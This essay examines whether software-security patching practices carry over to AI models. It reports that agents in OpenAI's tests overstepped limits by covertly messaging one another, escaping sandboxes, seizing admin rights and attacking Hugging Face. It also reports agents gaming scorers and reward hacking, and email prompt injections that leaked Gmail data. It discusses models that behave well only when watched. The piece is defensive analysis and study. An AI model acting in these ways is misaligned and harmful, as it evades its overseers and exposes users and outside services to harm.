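In June 2025, the security company Radware told OpenAI that one email could make ChatGPT leak a user's private data. The flaw, which Radware called ShadowLeak, affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information from the web and from a user's connected Gmail account. According to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), attackers could hide instructions in an email using text too small or too pale to notice, and the agent followed them when it read the email during an ordinary task. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) adds that the data left directly from OpenAI's servers.

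The agent had sent the data out inside a web address it had built itself. OpenAI's repair in early August stopped ChatGPT from building or altering addresses, so it could open links only exactly as it received them.

After this fix, ChatGPT still followed instructions in a stranger's email and could still open links the email supplied, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*. Radware found a way to leak data with unaltered links and reported it on 26 September, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak. OpenAI fixed the new leak 81 days later, and Radware (2026) made it public in January.

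ChatGPT can store notes about a user in a memory that it consults in later chats, so an attacker who plants an instruction there can affect all of those chats. Another of OpenAI's protections stopped ChatGPT from using the memory after it had read from a connected service in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use the memory first and then read from a connected service. The Linux and Apple checks had a similar gap because they set a maximum but no minimum.

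The two leaks share a root cause, as far as outsiders can tell. In both, the model treated a stranger's text as instructions while it had access to private data and a way to send that data out. The repair narrowed the ways to send data out but left the other two conditions in place, so the second leak is a variant of the first. The fault lay in both the model and the software around it. A leak would have been prevented either by a model that reliably ignored instructions in emails or by software that cut off outside links once the model had read private mail.

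It is less clear how OpenAI enforced its rule about links. If ordinary software compared each link with the original, the check may have been reliable but too narrow. If OpenAI had trained or instructed the model to refuse, the model might also have failed to refuse some wordings. Radware's new method didn't break the rule, so its success is consistent with either kind of enforcement.

The December repair seems to have been broader. According to Particle.news' short summary *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ChatGPT is no longer allowed to open links from emails, with some exceptions. But Radware had also hidden instructions in files that users shared with ChatGPT, and it says any connected source could carry them, including documents and support tickets. A rule that covered only emails would not block attacks through those sources, although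 OpenAI may have done more than the summary mentions.

Neither leak is known to have been a zero-day. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, says that data thefts had already occurred, but its summary is labeled as AI-generated, and Radware describes only its own demonstrations. In eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, a Radware executive says attackers are already exploiting companies' inability to see what their agents do, but this is a general claim, and Radware sells protection for agents. The case is closer to Stone's discovery that the splwow64 patch didn't work than to the attacks on Internet Explorer.

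### Agents that found their way back

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A repair that OpenAI had made a few days earlier is more useful than the break-in for a comparison with variants of patched vulnerabilities.

OpenAI ran these agents in sandboxes, most without direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, an OpenAI-run server that could fetch packages from the internet.

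According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in May an agent that was missing a file left a note on the Artifactory server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. Later that month, agents got Artifactory to send internet requests on their behalf. In late June, they became administrators by exploiting a flaw in how it renewed credentials. By 4 July they had overloaded the server, and OpenAI's security team began to investigate the next day.

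The team rebuilt Artifactory, and the tests resumed on 7 July. This is what the repair did to each failure:

| Failure | Before the repair | Repair of 5–6 July | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages | Notes in files, written with a shared login | Removed the login; the rebuild also wiped the notes | Notes in folder names, with no login, from 8 July |
| Agents reach the internet | Artifactory sends requests for them | Restricted the kinds of request | Artifactory sends requests for them again, from 8 July |
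| Agents become administrators | Flaw in renewing credentials | Blocked the affected routes | Flaw in processing one type of package, on 13 July |

Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed soon after the rebuild, so a quick check on 6 July would have suggested that the repair had worked. The first successful attempt came less than 47 hours after the new server went online.

The message board is the clearest variant. Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, as noted in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI wanted the agents isolated from one another but gave them a shared service where each could leave traces for the others, and removing the login closed one way of doing so.

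Whether the renewed internet access was a variant depends on how broadly one describes the root cause. OpenAI calls the July flaw separate and previously unknown. But both before and after the repair, agents reached the internet because a server that accepted their requests was connected to it. An engineer who described the cause that way would have searched for every request that could make Artifactory contact another site. OpenAI's report doesn't describe the code in enough detail for outsiders to compare the flaws.

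The administrator flaws look unrelated, except that they had the same result. On 9 July, agents obtained ordinary credentials but failed to turn them into administrator rights, which suggests that this part of the repair worked. They gained those rights four days later through a different part of the program.

### Why the July repair was too narrow

The people who made the repair did not understand the problem they were fixing. One OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. The leaders responsible for the July response still did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that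 the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI removed a login and blocked a known flaw, then restarted tests with the same kinds of agents, which still had reasons to look for another way out. Those fixes would have been sensible against an outside intruder who had stolen a password.

The agents that rebuilt the board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that attempts to probe hidden files, network settings and the limits of tools became more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that some of these attempts earned a reward. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to copy the original, and training reinforced this behavior.

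Wiping the server could not remove what the model had learned. With ordinary software, someone outside the system has to look for the next variant, but here the agents looking for it were part of the repaired system. The argument about nearest unblocked strategies predicts roughly this, although the agents found their new routes while working on tasks rather than through further training.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the OLMo 2 experiment, which tested the suspected cause directly. OpenAI measured a rise in bad behaviour with its own monitoring tools and says only that this "may have contributed". METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

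### Was the model at fault, or the test?

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

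(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

According to METR, ExploitGym's developers unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Agents that could neither succeed nor stop had more reason to look for a way around the test, and OpenAI had let some of them work for far longer than its public products allow.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reduced a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold by adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally has. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the same reduction had applied to those 700, about seven would still have taken part. They might have achieved little without the others, but a single agent started the main board, and a single agent posted the stolen logins that the attack relied on.

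The model's behaviour was still partly to blame. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, though OpenAI quotes a few that refused. Agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the problem wasn't confined to the research model. On 19 July, agents running on a third model found keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to become administrators again. Retraining only the research model would have left other models able to use those keys, just as a SharePoint update could not invalidate keys that an attacker had already copied.

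A separate test supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions when Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated network. In one, it used a login token that another company's agent had left in public view, and opened accounts with outside services. The agents had internet access in this test, so they didn't need a flaw in Artifactory to do this. But nobody had told them how they were allowed to use the internet, and the institute names this as a possible cause.

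The two main reports also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says a primary driver was looking up solutions online. METR concludes that the attack was mostly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Many agents already knew how to produce the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The difference matters for the repair, because training agents not to look up answers might do little to stop them from deceiving a scorer.

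METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than 1,000 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or assess OpenAI's planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. Public information shows that the model and its surroundings both contributed, but because of these limits it does not show how much each did.

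### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and then made much broader repairs. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, removed Artifactory from the research environment altogether and shut down the research model within days. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also suspended part of its training.

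Under the new rules, high-risk workloads may not have any direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies stored web pages. The rule specifies the result OpenAI wants instead of listing forbidden routes, so it also covers routes that nobody has found yet. OpenAI enforces it with separate controls at the sandbox and in the wider network, so one flaw should not be enough to let a workload out. The rule still depends on those controls working. The exception needs particular scrutiny because, in May, agents used an existing web-page service to set up their own relay on Hugging Face's site.

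OpenAI is also changing the model's training. It now rewards agents for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Its two August reports describe this training but give no results on held-out variants. As the experiments with fixes aimed at a single benchmark showed, agents that learn to stop on impossible hacking tasks won't necessarily stop on a spreadsheet task with a missing file, like the one where the problem began in May.

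Another repair is a monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting such behaviour, so this may be little more than rerunning an old proof of concept. A monitor that detects this message board could miss one that looks different, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

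### Similar failures at other companies

METR said that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic also temporarily paused some of its training.

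These incidents may well have a common cause, since the companies train their models in similar ways and reward them for completing tasks. But they don't show that repairs failed, because a change to OpenAI's servers doesn't fix Anthropic's. The incidents are more like the font flaw that Apple and Microsoft had both copied from Adobe. An analyst would need to know what Anthropic had already repaired before calling one of its incidents a repeat failure.

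### What a count would need

Nobody could produce a figure for AI failures comparable to Google's share of variants without records of:

- each failure, with the version of the model, its instructions and its tools
- the root cause and the evidence for it
- what the developers changed, and when
- whether the original failure still occurred after the change
- all repairs, including those that no related failure followed

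Public databases lack most of this information. The OECD entry on ChatGPT, for example, mentions a fix but not the earlier repair that the leak bypassed. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. That would provide the first two items, but the rest would have to come from the companies' own repair records.

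Analysts would also have to agree on what counts as one failure. If OpenAI's repair of 5–6 July counts as a single repair, the share of repairs followed by a variant would be 100%. Counting the table's three rows separately would make it one in three (33%), or two in three (67%) if the analyst accepts the broader description of the internet flaw.

Some developers may already have enough cases for a useful estimate of how often patched failures return in a related form. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, which are ways its models found to score well without doing a task as intended. It doesn't say how many of the patched hacks came back in a related form.

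## Which security practices can be used on models, and where do they stop?

Every main security practice has a version for models, but most only sample a model's behaviour, so they can't show that a failure is gone. Sampling is often good enough for failures that people can notice and survive, but not for a failure that must never happen.

| Software practice | Version for models | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
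| Root cause analysis | Tracing a failure to training data, rewards or patterns inside the model | Outsiders rarely have the data |
| Variant search | Generating many related test scenarios automatically | Nobody knows how many failures the search missed |
| Checking the patch | Testing on held-out variants before release | The result covers only similar cases |
| Regression tests | Rerunning old failures on every new model | One rerun proves little |
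| Disclosure | Reporting flaws to developers | Reports rarely reach other developers with the same flaw |
| Class-level repair | Limiting what a misled model can do | It blocks some useful tasks |

### From a known failure to its variants

Root cause analysis has worked in a few cases, such as OpenAI's goblins and the harmful answers from OLMo 2. In both cases, the researchers had the training data. Testers who don't know the cause can still describe the unwanted behaviour and look for other situations that produce it.

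Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a tool that automates this search. A tester gives Bloom a description, for example that an assistant obeys instructions in emails its user did not write, and may add sample conversations. Language models then do the rest:

1. One model works out how the behaviour might arise and why it matters.
2. It writes scenarios, each with a user, a set of instructions and an environment.
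3. Another plays the user and the tools in a conversation with the model under test.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

Bloom then reports the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models on four behaviours this way, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. They say the tests took only a few days to design and generate.

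To test Bloom, the researchers instructed models to show ten odd habits, such as flattery or defending the feelings of objects, and ran the tool on each model with and without its instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine habits. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from reading the conversations that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The best judge's scores also agreed well with human scores on 40 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.86), though the team had refined its prompts using mistakes made by that judge and others.

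This is reasonable evidence that Bloom finds common behaviour in a model. A failure that needs a rare cue, like the one that returned only when the prompt asked for Python formatting, would be much harder to find. The result also depends on which model does the testing. One of the planted habits was a cheerfulness that grows during the conversation. The instructed and ordinary models differed on it by only about one point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points with other testers. A developer who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit was hardly there.

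Sample conversations, like a narrow code query, make the search more productive but may also keep it close to the failure that testers already know. In one test, the model has to choose the best of several options, one of which it supposedly wrote. Bloom found more cases of models favouring their own work when it was given an example of this format. Without examples, it tended to generate a different format, which was also valid but produced fewer cases.

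Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used on their repaired models, searches more widely. Testers give it starting instructions for many kinds of situations, and it may find problems nobody asked about. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that the first version, with 111 starting instructions, drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse among 14 models. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is.

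Both tools simulate the world around the model, and some models detect this. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the tests became more realistic after people rewrote the starting instructions and a classifier began sending implausible messages back for rewriting before the tested model received them. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Anthropic worked mainly from cases where a model wrote that it was in a test, and it has no firm evidence yet about models that detect a test without writing that they have.

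The added realism also made some tests weaker. Opportunities to misbehave now appeared later, among ordinary material, and some models missed them. Those models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but this doesn't show that they would have resisted an opportunity they noticed.

### Trying to defeat a repair before release

Engineers reviewing a patch try to get around it, as Stone did with splwow64. Many model developers still test a defence against a fixed list of attacks, which is closer to rerunning the old proof of concept.

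Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much difference this makes for prompt injection. Their system starts with known attacks and ranks them by how often they succeed. A language model uses the ranking to guess what kind of defence it faces and writes a new attack, which is tested and added to the ranking. The model sees only whether its attacks succeed, as an outsider would, and gets only a few tries.

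Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models. In the clearest case, the filter PIGuard blocked every attack on the fixed list when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks got through. They also cite earlier work in which more powerful attackers, with access to the model's parameters, full knowledge of the defence and a lot of computing power, brought the attack success rate back above 90% against many published defences.

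Outside evaluators can help make such tests more reliable by withholding some examples from developers. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, promises developers representative examples of each flaw but reserves the right to hold some back, such as part of a set of attack texts, so that it can later verify the repair. Developers can't train on these held-out variants, even by accident. The variants could still come from the same source as the examples the developers received, in which case passing them would be weaker evidence that the repair works.

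### What do 300 clean tests show?

If the repaired email assistant passes all 300 independent held-out variants in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, 100,000 comparable uses would produce 1,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker who tries 300 new wordings has a 95% chance of at least one success if each has an independent 1% chance of working.

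The calculation also depends on conditions that real tests often fail to meet:

- **The variants must be independent.** Bloom has a setting that writes ten scenarios and alters each of them four times, which gives 50 tests. At the same ratio, 300 tests would come from only 60 scenarios. If all versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the developers really have 60 results, and the upper bound rises to about 5%, or 5,000 failures in 100,000 uses.
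- **The judge must notice failures.** If it misses one in five, 300 tests are worth about 240, and the bound rises to 1.25%.
- **The variants must resemble the cases met in use.** Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many of the starting instructions could provoke the behaviour at all, and that number is largely arbitrary. Failures may be rarer among ordinary requests than in scenarios designed to provoke them, and more common among requests from a skilled attacker.
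- **The developers must not have used the tests to make or choose the repair.** Suppose they try 20 repairs, each of which leaves a true failure rate of 1%, and release one that passes all 300 tests. Each repair has a 4.9% chance of passing (0.99^300), so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.049)^20, or about 63%, if the results are independent. The repair they release is no better than the other 19.

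The last condition is hard to meet for long. Each time developers look at the result and adjust the repair, the test loses some of its value, even if no test case enters the training data. They then need new variants, and automated tools can write thousands of them with little effort. But if the same tool and the same description produce every batch, the new variants may have the same gaps as the old ones.

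Variety therefore matters more than the number of variants. If the first 300 variants were all emails, the next 300 would probably be more useful as calendar invitations, web pages and shared files.

### Rerunning old failures on new models

Developers who train a new model can bring back an old failure without touching the earlier fix, much as Safari's developers brought back an old vulnerability when they cleaned up the history code. The natural protection is to save the input that caused each failure and rerun it on every new version.

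Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it is a major part of the tests Britain's AI Security Institute runs to see whether models would sabotage AI research. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that recent models from several companies scored better than their predecessors on most of the behaviours Petri measures. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was grading its own models, although it also used judge models from Google and OpenAI. It has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make the results more credible to outsiders.

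These audits differ from a software regression test because Petri plays out each scenario afresh, so the same instructions can lead to different conversations depending on how the model responds. Bloom also offers a mode that repeats exactly the same prompt, for tests with a single question and answer. Fixed prompts make two models easier to compare, but they can leak into training data. Gupta and colleagues warn that models may become better at recognising Bloom's tests if developers train on them.

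Even with a fixed prompt, a model may answer differently each time, so one clean rerun is weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose an old failure occurred in 7% of attempts, the rate at which OLMo 2 complied with disguised harmful requests. A model whose fault was unchanged would pass a single rerun 93% of the time. Developers would need 42 clean reruns before the chance of missing the fault fell below 5%.

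Small increases are harder to detect. Developers would need about 2,300 tests on each of the two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Running that many tests is affordable for short conversations but expensive for agents that work for hours.

The Safari case also suggests storing more than the original example. Its test covered the reported path but did not detect the variant when it came back. For the email assistant, developers would also store the French version, the calendar invitation, and some harmless emails that the assistant should act on. Without the harmless emails, a new model could pass by ignoring its user.

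### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

Researchers usually keep a software vulnerability private until a patch is ready, which gives the maker time to protect users. If no repair exists, keeping the flaw private may only leave users unaware of it.

Transluce's policy, dated August 2026, separates two kinds of flaw. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, clearly undesirable and useful to attackers, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce normally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities first and publishes within 60 days. It treats most problems with a model's behaviour, such as sycophancy or deception, as "behavioral flaws" and decides about advance notice case by case. Its considerations include whether a fix is feasible or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, and whether publication would help people choose safer products.

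Under this definition, a flaw could move from one category to the other when someone finds a way to fix it. Universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, already count as security vulnerabilities, although developers often can't remove the underlying weakness. The policy seems to classify them by the harm attackers could do.

Because repairs to machine learning systems are often partial, Lohn and Hoffman's 2022 CSET report recommended that disclosures both emphasise ways to limit the harm and inform users and their security teams as well as vendors.

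Companies have begun to pay for reports of this kind. OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse and safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's older security programme had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

*Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the new programme covers attacks in which someone else's text takes control of an agent, but only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing reports they can't confirm, but it also excludes attacks that are still dangerous. If an email takes over an assistant 10% of the time, an attacker who sends it to 20 people has about an 88% chance of at least one success.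 The public programme also excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for particular harms, such as biological risks.

Companies that receive reports of flaws also tend not to share them with other companies. This matters more for models than for most software, because an attack on one model will often work on others, even when the companies share no code. *FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. *FLARE-AI* describes flaw reporting for AI as "decades behind" that for software.

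The FLARE-AI team has built a form that prepares one report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a researcher a day or more. The form was a working demonstration when they released it in July 2026, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. It may make reporting easier, but there are no results yet on whether it leads developers to repair flaws sooner.

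### Limiting what a misled model can do

The repairs that removed whole classes of software bugs enforced an exact rule at a point the code had to pass through. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, takes a similar approach to prompt injection. It leaves the model unchanged and limits what the model's mistakes can affect.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send the plumber's latest invoice to their accountant:

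1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the emails, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and makes all the calls to tools such as email.
3. When the plan needs something from an email, a second, quarantined model reads it and returns the answer. This model has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
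5. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against the developers' policies and allows or blocks the call.

If the plumber's email contains an instruction to forward all invoices to an outside address, only the quarantined model reads it. That model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a wrong answer, and the plan still contains one invoice and one recipient. If the plan had taken the recipient's address from an email, the attacker could have changed it. The labels are meant for this case, since they let the interpreter detect that the address came from an untrusted source.

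An ordinary sandbox is less precise. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandboxed agent is allowed to send email at all, an attacker can have it send private data in a message that looks normal.

CaMeL does not stop an attacker from making the quarantined model give false answers, such as a wrong invoice amount or a misleading summary, and the user may act on them. Its protection also depends on people writing correct policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, which has features that make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information flows.

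Ma and colleagues found that some defences that restrict what an agent may do still gave protection against their adaptive attacks. But most of the ten defences they tested were either insecure or made the agent considerably less useful.

An example from Nikolaou and colleagues shows how a policy on data sources can make an agent less useful. A user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message. Anyone in the channel could have written the text containing the address, so a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients would block the message, even though the user asked for it. Developers could relax the policy, which would let some attacks through, or have the agent ask for confirmation, which would give the user more to do.

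Some requests don't fit the design. Ma and colleagues distinguish requests that state the action and its details, requests that state the action but leave the details to a document, and requests that leave both to a document, such as "do what my landlord's email asks". Attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind. These requests are also the hardest to plan without reading the email, so CaMeL would probably have to refuse them or give up much of its protection. The user has asked the assistant to follow instructions written by someone else, so the rule against doing so no longer matches what the user wants.

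CaMeL's policies also look at one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts and must close or escalate every ticket it opens. No single call breaks this rule, because the failure is a call that never happens. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs, with rules such as

Always (ticket open ⇒ Eventually (ticket closed))

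If the plan breaks a rule, the checker produces a sequence of steps that would break the rule, and the model uses that sequence to repair the plan. The check is conservative about loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

These designs cover failures that developers can describe as a forbidden action or flow of data. With sycophancy or bad medical advice, the harm is in the text of the answer, and no interpreter can recognise it by checking where the data came from. The designs also assume that the user is trustworthy and that any threat comes from outsiders who mislead the assistant. In OpenAI's July incident, however, the agents looked for the way out themselves. Policies on tool calls might have blocked some of what they did, but the agents were also attacking the server that connected them to the outside world.

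### When can developers afford to wait for failures?

Most of these practices start with a failure that has already happened. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) describes when it is acceptable to respond only after a failure. It calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and all that matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

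When each mistake does little harm, developers can train on cases as they arise and don't have to foresee the difficult ones. If users start making new kinds of requests, the system may do badly until developers retrain it, but the total harm stays small.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining on the latest data takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what its developers want, to about

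ρ k √T

Suppose a bad answer from a shop's chatbot costs at most $10 and retraining takes effect after 100 answers. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula gives a loss of $1 million over a million answers, or $1 per answer, and $10 million over 100 million answers, or 10 cents per answer. The average loss keeps falling as the system learns. But if one answer could cost $1 trillion, the formula would allow losses so large that staying within its limit would not be reassuring.

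He doesn't prove that neural networks can meet this goal. The standard proof needs a simpler kind of learning problem, but he argues informally that something similar should hold for networks.

The delay k is measured in decisions rather than days. If a model has 10 million conversations a day (an invented figure) and the company needs two weeks to repair it, the model will have 140 million conversations before it is fixed. A mistake that does little harm in each conversation can therefore do a lot of harm in total. Switching the model off or returning to an older version shortens the delay, if the company notices the mistake in time.

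The argument also assumes that developers can tell a bad decision from a good one, since otherwise they would train the system on the wrong answers. Christiano warns that even if every decision were low-stakes, AI systems might make a situation much worse in thousands of small steps, none of which people understood well enough to correct. Developers can therefore safely wait for a failure only if it is both visible and survivable.

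A commenter on the post seems too confident in saying that existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem. The goblin mentions were harmless and easy to see, yet they increased over several releases before OpenAI found the cause. If a fault pleases users, as flattery often does, developers who train on user ratings could make it worse without noticing.

Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into this low-stakes part and "handling catastrophes", which he says he doesn't quite know how to formulate. Developers have no examples of the first catastrophe to train on, and it may do irreversible harm, so there may be no chance to retrain.

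### Can developers repair the near misses first?

One possible reply is that catastrophic failures share causes with milder ones. A model that would help build a biological weapon might first help with a less dangerous pathogen, or give a tester one more step than it should. If developers fix these milder failures and their variants, they may remove the cause before it does serious damage.

A simple calculation shows when this would work. Suppose one cause produces m near misses for every catastrophe, in random order, and people notice and understand a share d of them. If the first near miss they understand leads to an immediate and complete repair, the chance that the catastrophe comes before it is

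1 ÷ (1 + m d)

If there are 99 near misses per catastrophe and people notice all of them, the chance is 1%. If people understand only one in five, it rises to nearly 5%. If the catastrophe has a separate cause that produces no near misses, the chance is 100%.

The reply therefore assumes that mild failures share a cause with the severe one, that they are much more common, that someone recognises their significance, and that the repair is quick and also prevents the severe failure. OpenAI's July incident shows how these assumptions can fail. The agents' notes on the shared server and their first routes to the internet were near misses, but the people who led the repair did not understand the pattern, and the break-in followed within a week.

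The first assumption is the hardest to check. A model might behave well whenever misbehaviour would be noticed and corrected, and badly only when the opportunity was large and real. Such a model would produce few near misses, and fixing them might only teach it to be more careful. Current tests can't rule this out, because good behaviour in a test is least informative when the model recognises the test.

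Near misses are the best evidence developers have about failures they can't risk letting happen. A bounty that pays only for attacks that work at least half the time will exclude many of these near misses.

Developers can also lower the stakes. If the email assistant can't send anything to a new address without the user's approval, one successful prompt injection does much less harm, which lowers ρ. Monitoring that stops an agent within minutes lowers k. With enough of these limits, some high-stakes uses become low-stakes ones, where learning from failures works. But dangerous information in an answer does harm as soon as the wrong person reads it, so developers have to block that answer before anyone sees it.
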